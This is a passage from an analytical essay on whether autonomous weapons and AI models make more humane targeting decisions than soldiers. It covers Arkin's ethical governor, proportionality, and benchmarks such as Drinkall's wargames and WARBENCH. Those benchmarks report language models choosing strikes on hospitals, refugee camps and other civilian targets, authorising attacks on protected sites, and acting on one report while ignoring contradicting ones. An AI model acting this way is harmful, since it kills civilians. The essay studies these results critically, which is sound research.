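Every step so far depends on the robot correctly identifying what its sensors detect. The governor can block an attack on a wounded man only if he has been identified as wounded. Arkin and colleagues assume accurate identification in their research, but concede that it is "currently beyond the state-of-the-art in most situations". Arkin lists it among the "daunting problems remaining", along with translating treaties into a form that machines can use.

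The certainty threshold helps, but much less than one might expect in places where most people are civilians. Suppose that 20 of the 1,000 people in a market are fighters, and that a recognition program correctly identifies 95% of fighters and wrongly labels only 2% of civilians as fighters. It will label 19 fighters and about 20 civilians as fighters, so more than half of the people it labels are civilians, even though it is right about each group at least 95% of the time. If an order to engage fighters in the market is active and no prohibition applies, the governor will approve attacks on everyone labeled a fighter. Raising the threshold would spare some of the civilians but also miss more fighters.

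Now suppose the same program, with the same error rates, scans 1,000 vehicles in a desert, of which 980 are tanks. It will correctly identify 931 tanks and probably won't mislabel any civilian vehicles. Whether recognition is good enough therefore depends on how many civilians are around, which is one reason Arkin proposes these robots for narrow tasks in wars between states and not for the counterinsurgency campaigns of the time.

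It was reasonable for Arkin's team to work on the rules before anyone had solved perception, so the objection is not a reason to reject the design. But the simulations provide almost no evidence that a robot would wrongfully kill fewer people than soldiers do, because many of soldiers' mistakes are about who or what is in front of them, and the team gave the robot that information.

### Learning from examples

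Arkin's team wrote its rules by hand. Engineers could instead let a program learn from examples: experts label thousands of real or invented situations as "fire" or "hold fire", and an algorithm adjusts the program until its answers match theirs. Large language models, which learn from huge amounts of human writing, take this approach further. Learning from examples spares engineers from having to define a hostile act in formal logic, which is hopeless if the definition has to cover everything from a man reaching into his coat to a boat changing course.

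But somebody has to supply the labels. If the labels record what soldiers did, the program will learn the soldiers' mistakes, including any tendency to shoot people because of their clothes. Labels based on what military lawyers thought afterwards come from people who had hours to consider a decision and knew how it turned out. The program may also match the labels for bad reasons. If every funeral in the examples took place in daylight, it may fail to recognise one at dusk, and nobody will know about the problem until that happens.

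Arkin and colleagues excluded this kind of learning from the ethical parts of their robot. They cite the philosopher Andreas Matthias, who argued that it is hard to hold an operator responsible for a learning machine whose behaviour he can no longer predict. Their design allows changes only to the explicit list of rules, only between missions, and only if the system explains them to the operator. I doubt anyone could separate the two approaches so neatly today, because the part of the robot that identifies targets would almost certainly be a neural network. Such a program learns from examples and stores the results as numbers that people cannot easily interpret. Even a readable rule against bombing hospitals would not protect a hospital that the network had labelled as a warehouse.

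### A weapon that only knows what not to hit

The Australian researchers Jason Scholz and Jai Galliott have proposed a much less ambitious system, which they call "minimally just" AI. It would recognise certain people and objects that the law protects, such as those marked with a red cross and fighters who are surrendering, and refuse to strike them. People would still decide who is a lawful target and whether an attack is worthwhile. Scholz and Galliott contrast this with a "maximally just" machine, which would also reason about which attacks it should carry out. Arkin's governor is the leading attempt to build one.

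Suppose a pilot fires a missile at a truck, and two seconds before impact the missile's software detects a red cross on the truck's roof and steers the missile into an empty field. If the software had missed the cross, the missile would have hit the truck, as it would have without the software. If the software had detected a cross that wasn't there, the pilot would have wasted a missile. So the software's mistakes rarely make things worse for civilians, whereas a mistake by a robot that selects its own targets can kill someone no human decided to attack.

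In October 2015, an American aircraft crew attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, killing 42 people. The charity had given the military the hospital's coordinates, but the crew had taken off without the list of protected sites. A gun that checked its aim against such a list, and would not fire without an up-to-date copy, would probably have prevented the attack.

A weapon that recognises red crosses doesn't help most civilians, such as a farmer with a shovel, because they don't wear or carry any protective sign. It would also give fighters more reason to paint crosses on their own trucks, which is already a war crime. Crews might take less care over their targets if they expect the weapon to catch their errors, and enough carelessness could lead to more deaths overall, even though the software never causes an attack itself. Still, this design seems to me the most convincing,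 because it needs the fewest assumptions. But it gives hardly any support to autonomous weapons in particular, since an army can fit the same software to a missile that a person aims and fires.

### Why proportionality is hard to program

A camera can detect a red cross by its shape, but no visible sign shows whether an attack is proportionate. A program would have to estimate the civilian harm and the military advantage, then decide whether the harm is excessive compared with the advantage.

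The harm is the easiest of these to estimate, since armies already use software to predict blast damage, although somebody still has to work out how many people are in the building. The advantage depends on the rest of the war. A bridge may be worth a great deal when enemy tanks are about to cross it and nothing once they have all crossed. A drone above the bridge can't observe that value, so it has to get it from a person or from a model of the whole campaign.

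In Arkin's prototype, a person rates the target's importance from 1 to 5, and a table gives the greatest civilian harm allowed at each level. Level 1 allows none, level 2 allows low harm, levels 3 and 4 allow medium harm, and level 5 allows high harm. The team describes these entries as purely hypothetical. Because "high" is the top category, the table sets no upper limit on harm for the most important targets. The table is easy to program, but choosing the numbers still requires difficult moral judgments.

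The lawyer Elliot Winter has suggested choosing them by measuring both sides of the balance in lives. Suppose a rocket launcher will probably kill 30 people in a nearby town unless somebody destroys it, and an attack on it will probably kill four civilians. A program can compare 30 with four. The suggestion works well here because the reason for destroying the launcher is to save lives.

It works much less well for most of what armies do. Capturing a hill may save lives by shortening the war or cost lives by provoking a counterattack, and nobody can credibly estimate either effect. Someone also has to decide whose lives count. If enemy soldiers count as much as everyone else, an attack on a barracks will usually look like a terrible mistake, although the law plainly allows it. If only one's own side counts, a commander could justify killing many foreign civilians to protect a few troops.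 Even when both numbers are available, the law prohibits "excessive" harm, not harm that exceeds the advantage. We can't use Winter's unit to determine whether four deaths would be excessive if the attack was going to save five people, or three.

Many lawyers and philosophers object more fundamentally that civilian lives and military advantage are incommensurable, meaning that no common unit measures both. I think that's right, but it doesn't make comparison impossible. Commanders compare the two all the time. Nearly everyone agrees, without needing a common unit, that killing a hundred civilians to destroy one parked jeep would be excessive and that killing one civilian to stop an armoured division would not be. A programmer could code the clear cases and have the weapon hold fire in the rest.

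A programmer has to decide in advance, for cases he can only guess at, whereas a commander can judge a case when it arises and defend the judgment afterwards before a court, which asks what a reasonable person with the same information would have done. Armies have also set some limits in advance for human crews. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American commanders needed the defense secretary's approval for any air strike that they expected to kill more than 30 civilians. A weapon could follow a similar limit. For example, a commander might decide that a particular launcher is worth a risk to at most two civilians, for the next hour only, and the weapon would hold its fire if it counted more than two. The commander would still decide how much risk to civilians the target justifies, so the weapon's humaneness would depend on how good that limit is and how well the weapon can count.

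### Is it impossible for a machine always to choose rightly?

Englert, Siebert and Ziegler (2014), in *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, argue that no amount of engineering could produce a machine that always acts morally. They describe an engineer, possibly a reformed villain, who delivers software to control a railway switch. She hands over all the code, but it may contain a trap that would send a trolley into a group of workers on a certain date or after a certain sequence of signals. A robot guard must detain her if the trap can ever go off, and release her if it can't. The code fully determines the right answer, but no program can find it for every piece of software she might deliver.

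The proof relies on the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will eventually stop or run for ever. It goes like this:

1. Suppose that somebody has written a checker that always solves the halting problem correctly.
2. We can then write a contrary program. It takes the code of any program, uses the checker to find out whether that program would stop if it ran on its own code, and does the opposite. It runs for ever if the answer is yes, and stops if the answer is no.
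3. Now run the contrary program on its own code. If it stops, the checker's answer must have been no, which was wrong. If it runs for ever, the answer must have been yes, which was also wrong.
4. So no such checker can exist.

Englert and colleagues build railway switch software that simulates another program for a limited number of steps that depends on the input's length, and springs a trap only if that program stops in time. The switch software always finishes quickly. Some input will spring the trap if and only if the other program eventually stops, so a guard that could spot every trap could solve the halting problem, which is impossible. In their military version, drones inspect the autopilots of self-driving convoys and may use deadly force only against convoys that terrorists have reprogrammed.

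The proof is sound, but it does little to weaken the case for autonomous weapons, which requires that machines cause fewer wrongful deaths than soldiers, not that they are always right. The proof also concerns machines with unlimited memory. A real computer has a finite number of possible states, so a program that runs forever must repeat one. In principle a checker could detect the repetition, though this might take longer than the age of the universe. Englert and colleagues acknowledge that the impossible cases may be rare and artificial. Few targeting decisions involve inspecting someone else's code, and checking a finite list of true-or-false rules, as the governor does, always ends.

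For the objection to favour soldiers over machines, soldiers would also have to escape the limit. Englert and colleagues expressly make no claim about what a human guard could do. If a computer could in principle reproduce human reasoning, the theorem applies to us too. The physicist Roger Penrose has argued that human mathematical insight goes beyond computation, but most logicians who have examined his argument reject it. Even if he is right, a human guard might still miss some traps, just as good programmers regularly miss bugs in their own code.

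The theorem matters more for inspecting the weapon's own software. No general method can prove that an arbitrary program will never do something forbidden, so a government can't accept whatever a manufacturer delivers and expect to test it thoroughly afterwards. Englert and colleagues, who would prefer that nobody developed these weapons, recommend that manufacturers supply a computer-checkable proof that the software meets its specification. This is realistic for a short set of explicit rules like the governor's, but much harder for a large neural network. Such a proof also doesn't help if the specification is wrong.

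### Measuring how hard the decision is

Arkin's team tested its designs on scenarios it had picked itself, and there was no accepted way to tell how difficult those scenarios were. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds experimental research for the American military, is trying to create one through its ASIMOV programme. According to DARPA's *ASIMOV* page, the programme aims to develop benchmarks that measure how ethically difficult a use of autonomy is and how ready a system is to perform in it. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Wanted* explains that the programme will not develop autonomous systems itself.

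The two simulations above show why it is useful to separate difficulty from readiness. A drone that makes no errors while attacking tanks in an empty desert has passed a much easier test than one that makes no errors at a funeral where armed men are standing among their families. If testers reported only the number of errors, the two drones would look equally humane. Keller, in *COVAR to explore ethical use of artificial intelligence (AI) and machine autonomy*, compares the idea to Technology Readiness Levels, a scale from the 1970s that engineers now widely use to describe how mature a technology is.

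In December 2024, DARPA announced that it had awarded seven contracts, each for a different approach (DARPA, 2024). *ASU researchers awarded DARPA contract to develop framework for measuring ethical readiness* (ASU News, 2025) reports that one went to a team from Arizona State University and the University of New South Wales. Keller describes a 24-month programme in two phases, so if the work began around the time of the announcement, it should finish around the end of 2026. It is unclear whether any team has yet published a benchmark that outsiders could apply to a real weapon.

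A device's maturity is easier to measure than a scenario's ethical difficulty. Engineers can agree that a device has worked in a laboratory but not yet in the field. But scoring the funeral as harder than the convoy requires deciding which considerations matter and how much, and people with different moral codes may rank the two differently. Testers also couldn't use a weapon's good score to compare it with soldiers unless they put a trained human crew through the same scenarios.

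## Do machines now decide more humanely than soldiers?

Nobody knows yet. There seems to be no published study that gave soldiers and machines the same decisions about whom to attack and scored both for humaneness. Researchers have tested language models on imaginary military decisions, and there are a few reports from Ukraine of drones that choose their own targets. Those drones use smaller image-recognition programs, but armies are considering language models for planning attacks. Most of the tests, like Arkin's simulations, give the machine a description of what is in front of it, so they measure how well it applies the rules, not how well it identifies what is there.

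### Ninety simulated wars

In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) ran 90 simulations of an air war among six imaginary countries, with a single language model playing all six. Each simulation lasted 14 turns. On each turn a country could take up to three of 30 actions, which ranged from sending a message to bombing a city. Fifteen of the actions were strikes. Five hit military targets, such as an airbase, and five hit dual-use targets, such as a bridge or a power station, which serve civilians as well as armies. The other five hit targets that Drinkall counted as purely civilian: a commercial airport, a refugee camp, a religious gathering, a hospital and a residential city.

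Each of three models played 30 times:

| Model | Runs with at least one civilian strike | Civilian strikes per run | Dual-use strikes per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | about two-thirds | 3.47 | 17.43 |
| GPT-4o | about one-third | 1.50 | 16.83 |
| Gemini 2.5 | about one-sixth | 0.90 | 14.77 |

A strike on a civilian target breaks the rule of distinction, but a strike on a dual-use target may be lawful. Llama was clearly worse than the other two at avoiding civilian strikes altogether. The gap between GPT-4o and Gemini could be due to chance, as could the differences in dual-use strikes.

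Each run involved 252 choices, with six countries taking three actions on each of 14 turns, and a program that picked at random would have hit civilian targets about 42 times. So the models had a strong tendency to avoid civilian targets, but they did not do so reliably. A commander who orders the bombing of a refugee camp is a war criminal even if their other 251 orders were lawful.

Drinkall also gave each dual-use and civilian target a number of expected civilian deaths, averaged from three real attacks. The numbers range from 5 for a bridge to 221 for a residential city. The average for the strikes the models chose rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five, as the models moved towards deadlier targets. The test is a poor guide to proportionality because military targets have no such number, so an attack on an airbase that killed fifty civilians nearby would count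 as causing no civilian deaths.

Each model had ten runs set in the South China Sea, ten in Eastern Europe and ten in the Middle East. The region had no detectable effect on civilian strikes but some effect on dual-use strikes. Gemini chose dual-use strikes 1.82 times as often in the Middle East as in the South China Sea, and 1.56 times as often in Eastern Europe. Llama chose them 1.48 times as often in Eastern Europe as in the South China Sea. Most other regional differences were small enough to be chance, though ten runs per region are too few to rule out a bias.

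Drinkall acknowledges that the design may have encouraged aggression, since half the available actions were strikes. Some countries also had the role of "revisionist" states, so a model may have bombed a hospital because it was playing a government that would. The game had no human players, who might also have bombed imaginary hospitals. The results are therefore evidence that these models are unsafe to rely on, but not that soldiers are better.

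### Plans for 136 situations from real wars

In *WARBENCH*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked nine newer models to act as tactical commanders and write a plan of action. They built 136 scenarios from conflicts since 1945 and removed country and place names. One resembles the 2008 battle for N'Djamena, the capital of Chad. Many of the scenarios contain legal traps, such as human shields, cultural sites, or military targets next to protected buildings.

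Three experts in military law turned the rules into checklists. Three language models then checked the plans against them, and a majority vote decided whether a plan had broken a rule. A model's compliance score is the share of the scenarios' legal constraints that its plans met.

| Model | Compliance | Scenarios refused |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.0% | 8.1% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 88.5% | 18.4% |
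| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.0% | 10.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 82.2% | 4.4% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 79.0% | 2.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 75.6% | 5.1% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 38.5% | 0.7% |
| Phi-3 Mini | 35.0% | 1.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 31.0% | 1.5% |

Even with the best score, 92%, a model facing three legal constraints would break at least one in about 22% of its plans, assuming its chances of respecting each are independent. Disproportionate force made up 38% of the recorded violations, attacks on protected sites 27%, and indiscriminate attacks on civilians 19%.

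The bottom three models are small enough to run on a laptop, and they frequently authorised attacks on hospitals or civilian areas without identifying these sites as protected. Engineers often compress such models further to fit them onto cheap hardware. Heavy compression cut the compliance of Llama-3.2-3B from 31% to 7.5%, and the compressed model still took 17 seconds on average per decision. Small models matter for autonomous weapons because a drone that has lost its radio link can use only the software it carries.

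Models that recognised more of the constraints also respected more of them, so overlooking a rule probably caused many of the violations. Telling five of the models to reason before answering raised their compliance by 3.8 percentage points on average.

Li and colleagues also removed or falsified parts of the descriptions to imitate the confusion of real combat. They scored the resulting plans for tactical quality, not legality. Claude Opus 4.6's score fell from 0.84 out of 1 to 0.74 when 40% of the information was missing, and to 0.52 when 60% was missing. When 40% of the information was contradictory, it fell to 0.48. The models tended to pick one report and ignore those that conflicted with it, instead of holding back or asking for clarification. The crew of the Vincennes, who were in a gun battle at the time, may have made much the same mistake.

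Across all nine models, refusals and compliance rise together, with a correlation of about 0.69, mainly because the small models rarely refused and rarely complied. The paper describes the two as "completely decoupled". A comparison of Claude and Gemini fits that description, since Claude refused fewer scenarios and broke fewer rules, but a more accurate conclusion is that refusal rates don't help anyone choose among the better models. Refusals also seem to depend on how politically sensitive a conflict is. The top three models in the table all refused scenarios based on the Arab-Israeli conflict, while no model refused any from the former Soviet Union.

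The biggest weakness is the marking. Claude, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek marked answers as well as being tested. In a check on 27 cases, five models using the checklists agreed with human experts 88.9% of the time on average, against 71.1% without them. Even with the checklists, the errors were large enough to blur the ranking of the top few models. The paper also dates the tests to January and February 2026, before OpenAI released GPT-5.4, so its account of the testing may contain a mistake. As in Drinkall's study, no human commanders took the test.

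### Higher scores on easier questions

Language models do better when asked only what the rules are. Johns, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested them in *ARMOR 2025* with 519 multiple-choice questions on the law of war, the rules of engagement and American military ethics regulations. The models they list scored between 81% and 95%, with lower marks on moral reasoning and the treatment of prisoners.

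One test question concerns a target whose destruction would bring a "significant" military advantage and probably kill 15 civilians. The correct answer restates the rules on proportionality and precautions, so a candidate can get full marks by recognising their wording, without deciding whether 15 deaths would be excessive. Johns and colleagues accept that a strong score is not evidence that a system is ready for autonomous use.

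Models also usually refuse openly criminal requests. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) describes a test in which eight models received 322 prompts asking for help violating humanitarian law, such as advice on targeting civilians. Most of the models refused more than 90% of the prompts.

GPT-4o refused over 98% of the criminal requests and answered about 95% of the questions in *ARMOR 2025* correctly, yet it attacked a civilian target in about a third of Drinkall's simulated wars. The three tests are too different for a precise comparison, but a model that can state a rule and refuses explicit requests to break it may still break it during a long task.

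Few of the tests require a model to interpret images. In *Engagement-Aware Agentic Pursuit-Evasion* (2026), three models that could do so defended an area in a simulation and had to tell civilian drones from hostile ones. Each model misjudged at least one of three civilian drones. Gemini 2.5 Flash classed one as hostile partly because it had propeller guards. Three pictures are far too few to estimate an error rate, and none of the targets was a person.

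### Reports from Ukraine

The best-documented harm to civilians from a drone that chose its own target happened in Zaporizhzhia, in southern Ukraine, on 6 July 2026. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*, Russian operators launched a small winged drone, a Molniya, towards a petrol station. Onboard software trained to recognise objects such as propane tanks then selected the exact point to hit. The drone failed to clear an apartment building, struck a wall and exploded near people sheltering below. It killed a 19-year-old accounting student, Tetiana Bubynets, and two men.

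The evidence that the drone acted autonomously is fairly good. Its computer was unencrypted, so Ukrainian investigators could read its terrain maps and the code that listed what it should attack. Nvidia confirmed that the modules photographed in recovered drones were its own. But the investigators belong to one side in the war. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) and Ruberry's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) also draw on the same New York Times investigation, so they don't confirm it independently. Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026) adds that both armies had used AI in drones before, but only to hit targets that an operator had chosen.

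The case shows that such a weapon can kill civilians, but it isn't clear that the software made a worse choice than a pilot would have. People decided to attack a petrol station in a city. The drone then flew into a building, as a badly piloted one might have done. Nobody has published the number of similar flights or how they ended, so we can't calculate an error rate from the deaths.

The claims on the Ukrainian side are harder to check. Mykhailo Fedorov, a former defence minister, told The New York Times that Ukrainian quadcopters had killed Russian soldiers in autonomous mode as early as 2024. HuffPost Greece's *Εξολοθρευτές στο μέτωπο* relays an account, possibly of the same event, that the drone manufacturer Alexander Kokhanovskyy gave New Scientist. He said a Ukrainian unit had sent ten drones to the front near Bakhmut, where they switched into a "Terminator" mode and attacked whatever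 they found. The drones sent back no video. Piloted drones flew over afterwards and found a truck and a couple of soldiers among the targets, and people inferred that the autonomous drones had killed the soldiers.

Kokhanovskyy was not there, and he has an interest in making the technology sound effective. But his account does not make it sound humane. He described drones that would kill anything they saw in the area. He mentioned no means of recognising a wounded or surrendering soldier, and without a video link nobody could have seen such a soldier and called off the attack.

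The most impressive figures are for guidance software. The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots* reports a CSIS estimate, based on interviews with soldiers and manufacturers, that software which steers a small drone through the last part of its flight raises its hit rate from 10–20% to 70–80%. Fewer misses should mean fewer accidental deaths. But a pilot chooses the target in these attacks, and if the pilot chooses a family's car, the software makes the people inside more likely to die.

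Pilots also lock the Bumblebee, another Ukrainian drone, onto a target and let its software complete the attack. VTC News' *Ukraine nâng cấp UAV AI, tự khoá mục tiêu* cites the manufacturer's figure of more than 1,000 combat flights by the spring of 2025, but that figure does not show how often the drone attacked the wrong target.

President Zelenskyy says that Russian soldiers surrendered when Ukrainian drones and ground robots captured a position without infantry. If so, people can surrender to a machine, at least when someone is watching through its cameras. The Decoder points out that unmanned machines are not necessarily autonomous, and that people steered the ground robots by remote control in a similar operation in 2024. There seem to be no published figures on how often autonomous weapons have recognised a surrender or attacked someone who was trying to give up.

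Evidence from outside Ukraine is no better. A United Nations panel suggested in 2021 that Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones had hunted retreating fighters in Libya in 2020, but it did not establish that the drones had chosen their own targets or killed anyone. The public record from these wars contains a few incidents and many claims, but not the numbers of engagements, wrongful attacks and missed surrenders needed to compare autonomous weapons with soldiers.

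### What would a fair comparison need?

A fair test of whether machines decide more humanely than soldiers would have to meet four conditions:

1. Both sides face the same scenarios, in the same proportions, because some are much harder than others.
2. Both sides get the same information and the same time. If the machine reads that a man is "a wounded combatant" while the soldier sees a blurred figure on the ground, the test has done the machine's hardest work for it.
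3. Trained soldiers take the test as a control group, rested and properly equipped unless exhaustion is part of the mission being tested.
4. Experts agree on the scoring beforehand and mark the decisions without knowing who made them.

The scoring has to include missed lawful targets as well as wrongful attacks. Otherwise a machine or soldier that never fired would get a perfect score.

The test also has to be large. Suppose soldiers wrongly attack in 5% of decisions and machines in 3%. Testers would need about 1,500 decisions from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual level of statistical significance. *WARBENCH* has 136 scenarios, so it would be too small even if soldiers had taken it.

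*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) is probably the closest published study. It compared how 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, and GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o played a wargame about a crisis between the United States and China near Taiwan. The players advised the president on matters such as whether American ships should hold fire and how much freedom to give a new AI weapon. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, GPT-4 chose 10, and GPT-4o chose 9.

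The models were more inclined than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more willing to leave targeting to the AI weapon. Describing the simulated players as pacifists or aggressive sociopaths did not significantly change their choices, which suggests that instructing a model to be merciful may not work.

This study had a human control group and gave the humans and the models nearly the same briefing. But the researchers designed the game to have no best answer, so nobody scored the decisions as humane or inhumane. They also told the models to imitate a team of people instead of asking for their own best decisions. The game was about strategy, not whom to shoot.

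The US Air Force has compared people and machines more directly. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the programme, reports in the Air Force Test Center's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that the best software took under a minute to produce plans, 97% of which were viable. People took around 19 minutes, and 48% of their plans were viable. In an earlier round, described in Air University's *Air Force experiments with AI boosts battle management speed accuracy*, the software was only about as accurate as people.

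The software did much better, but the comparison is between the best software and typical human performance, and the figures come from the organisation that ran the programme. Breaking Defense (2026) contrasts these results with other recent Air Force tests in which planning software made subtle errors. More importantly, "viable" here means tactically workable, so a plan could pass and still kill far more civilians than necessary. The published figures don't separate humane plans from inhumane ones.

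### How fewer errors can lead to more wrongful deaths

Even a fair test would leave out how often armies use the weapons. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that soldiers make a wrongful attack in 5 of every 100 engagements and machines in 3 of every 100. If an army replaces soldiers with machines in 100 engagements, wrongful attacks fall from 5 to 3. But if it uses the machines in 300 engagements because they are convenient, wrongful attacks rise from 5 to 9, even though the machines make fewer of them per engagement. With these error rates, the advantage disappears once the army fights about 167 engagements for every 100 it would have fought before.

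An increase like this is plausible, because a drone that selects its own targets doesn't need a pilot or a radio link. A module that lets a drone navigate by itself costs $50 to $100, according to The Decoder. A commander who can launch more attacks with the same number of soldiers, without risking any of them, may attack targets he would previously have left alone.

In the example, the machines do more harm than soldiers only if the extra 200 engagements would not have happened without them, and nothing else the army does becomes less harmful as a result. If soldiers would otherwise have fought all 300, they would have made 15 wrongful attacks, and the machines prevented six. The extra attacks might also replace shelling that would have killed more people, or end the battle sooner.

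Error rates also don't show how the errors are distributed. One frightened soldier may mistake a crop sprayer for a rocket launcher while the soldier next to him gets it right. If a recognition program makes that mistake, every drone with the same software may make it too, and the drones could attack crop sprayers across a region before anybody notices. But engineers can correct the fault in every drone at once, which isn't possible with soldiers.

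Even if autonomous weapons are more humane in particular operations, a government that bought them could still kill more people wrongfully if it used them often enough. To avoid that, it would have to limit how often its forces use the weapons as well as set a standard for their accuracy.

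## Does a humane decision require understanding, compassion or conscience?

Many critics would refuse to call an autonomous weapon's decisions humane even if a fair test showed that it made fewer wrongful attacks than trained soldiers. Some think a weapon that doesn't understand people will eventually kill the wrong ones, however well it did in the test. Others think its test performance is irrelevant. In *On banning autonomous weapon systems*, the philosopher Peter Asaro (2012) separates the empirical question of whether a machine could make life-and-death decisions to an acceptable standard from the moral question of whether it ought to make them at all.

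### The children with toy guns

Human Rights Watch argued in 2012 that autonomous weapons lack a necessary understanding of people. It used the example that Heller rewrote with a terrified recruit. In the original, a mother runs after her two children, who have toy guns, and shouts at them to stop. A weapon might detect only one person running towards it and two people with guns. Human Rights Watch reasoned that telling who is a threat requires judging people's intentions, and that this takes a grasp of their emotions that only a being with emotions can have.

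Heller answers that the law rarely requires anyone to know what another person is thinking. Soldiers may attack an enemy in uniform even if he is asleep, so they only need to recognise the uniform. Surrender also depends on what people do: a soldier lays down his weapon and raises his hands, an aircrew waggles the plane's wings, and a ship lowers its flag. A man who wants to surrender but keeps running with his rifle has not surrendered. A civilian who carries ammunition to troops at the front loses his protection from attack while he does it, whatever he feels about the war.

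Heller then considers how the case of the children might go:

1. The guns look like toys. The weapon only has to recognise objects, and Heller cites a commercial scanner that identifies some types of weapon with nearly 95% certainty.
2. The guns look real, but the mother shouts something like "put your toys down". The weapon has to understand speech, and software that knows her language has an advantage over a foreign soldier who doesn't.
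3. The guns look real and the mother shouts nothing that settles the matter. Somebody has to work out from her face and the children's movements that this is a game.

In the third version, Heller concedes that a human soldier would do better. The soldier could understand that the mother probably fears a terrible misunderstanding, and would be better at recognising play.

The first two versions are less favourable to machines than Heller suggests. The 95% figure is for recognising weapons, not for distinguishing toy rifles from real ones. The second version depends on a machine being able to pick out one woman's shout in a noisy street and connect it with what the children are holding. Heller is probably right that intentions hardly matter in a tank battle between two regular armies, but they matter much more in a town where the fighters dress like civilians, which is where children are likely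 to be.

*Robots and respect* (Sparrow, 2016) gives other examples in which the right answer depends on context. In some countries men carry rifles as a matter of honour. An old tank may stand in a playground for children to climb on, and an unconscious soldier may look just like one lying in ambush. Sparrow thought a computer would need human-level intelligence to handle such cases. The best language models now identify many legal traps, but only in written scenarios.

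A cautious rule can sometimes replace understanding because, as Arkin points out, a robot doesn't need to protect itself. A robot ordered not to fire at anyone until that person shoots will spare the children without recognizing that they are playing. But waiting puts people at risk when the robot is escorting troops or guarding a village, and commanders might also be unwilling to lose expensive machines this way. Understanding is therefore valuable here as a means of avoiding wrongful killings, and in some situations waiting would work as well or better.

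### Mercy where the law permits killing

Human Rights Watch also calls compassion "a key safeguard against the killing of civilians". The philosopher Alex Leveringhaus extends the point to enemy soldiers, arguing that as long as a person has to pull the trigger, that person remains free not to shoot. Asaro goes further and claims that international humanitarian law requires combatants to apply compassion.

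Heller thinks Asaro is wrong about the law, because nothing in it requires a soldier to spare a legitimate target out of pity. He seems to be right. Even a soldier who must treat a prisoner humanely can bandage him without caring about him. But this shows only that a merciless weapon could be lawful. Leveringhaus agrees about the law, and values mercy because it goes beyond what the law demands.

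Heller also replies that anger and fear do more harm than compassion prevents. Compassion can't stop a soldier from killing someone he mistakes for an enemy. Heller cites one estimate that misidentification caused 70% of civilian deaths in Afghanistan and Iraq, and another that it caused 50% of those in Afghanistan. Compassion also doesn't reliably prevent deliberate killing. The Early Warning Project, which tracks mass atrocities, listed 20 conflicts in which armed groups or governments were each intentionally killing more than 1,000 civilians a year.

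The figures on misidentification are good evidence that identifying targets more accurately could save more lives than greater compassion could. The figures on massacres show that compassion often fails, but they don't show that autonomous weapons would help. In many massacres the people in charge want the civilians dead, and they would program their weapons to kill them.

The philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser also worry that, unlike a soldier, a machine that makes no moral judgements could not refuse an immoral order. Heller replies that engineers could build the basic rules of war into a weapon so that no commander could override them. He adds that soldiers seem far more likely to carry out unlawful orders than to disobey them.

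A lock of this kind works only if the army wants it, and a government planning a massacre can buy weapons without one. If it uses soldiers instead, it needs hundreds of people to cooperate, and some of them may refuse, desert, warn the victims or testify later. Nobody can count the massacres that never happened because officers doubted that their men would obey, so comparing obeyed and disobeyed orders underestimates how much restraint soldiers provide. This restraint is probably the best reason to want compassionate people in an army, but it is most needed under the governments that are least likely to respect a ban on autonomous weapons.

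Heller also argues that compassion can mislead. At Anzio, in the Second World War, British soldiers saw a German enjoying the spring weather, unaware that he was exposed. They debated whether to shoot him and decided to scare him away. Their sergeant said they should have killed him, because his friends would now learn exactly where the British trenches were. Heller adds that the German might later have executed prisoners or murdered Jews.

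The sergeant had a serious point, since the soldiers' mercy put their own comrades in danger. Heller's addition is much weaker, because the German might also have deserted the next morning, and nobody at Anzio had evidence either way. Heller also warns that an army whose soldiers often refuse to kill will lose, which may be a disaster if it is defending its country. But Leveringhaus does not want soldiers to show mercy every time, and he accepts that it would be wrong to pity members of a genocidal militia who are about to commit a massacre.

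Engineers could program some mercy into a weapon. An army could program its robots never to fire at enemy soldiers who are bathing or sunning themselves without a weapon in reach. The robots would then spare such men every time, whereas a soldier's mercy depends on his mood and on who is with him. But programmers can cover only the situations they have thought of, and few would have thought of the enemy soldier Orwell chose not to shoot, who was holding up his trousers as he ran. Armies could already order their soldiers to spare unarmed bathers, but they have a military reason not to, which is that the men could fight again later. That reason would be just as strong if they used robots.

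### Killing for the right reasons

Even if a weapon spared as many people as a compassionate soldier, it would not spare them out of compassion. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser made this the centre of an argument in 2015, which runs roughly as follows:

1. It matters morally why someone kills, even if the killing is otherwise justified.
2. To kill for the right reasons, the killer must grasp those reasons and respond to them.
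3. A machine cannot do this.
4. So there is something wrong with letting machines kill, even if they always choose the right targets.

They support the first premise with the example of a racist who longs to kill people of a certain ethnicity. When his country fights a just war against an army of that ethnicity, he joins up and shoots only lawful targets. He breaks no rule, but most people would find his conduct disturbing. Some of that reaction may be to his hatred, which a machine doesn't have, so they also imagine a sociopath who fights by the rules and hates nobody, but never treats another person's suffering as a reason to act. The sociopath is much more like an autonomous weapon than the racist is.

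The examples show that we judge soldiers by their motives as well as their acts. It is less clear that motives should determine whom we send to fight. Suppose a general must choose between the sociopath, who will hit only the enemy, and a kind but clumsy soldier who will probably kill three villagers by mistake. The villagers have good reason to want the general to send the sociopath, even though the kind soldier is the better man.

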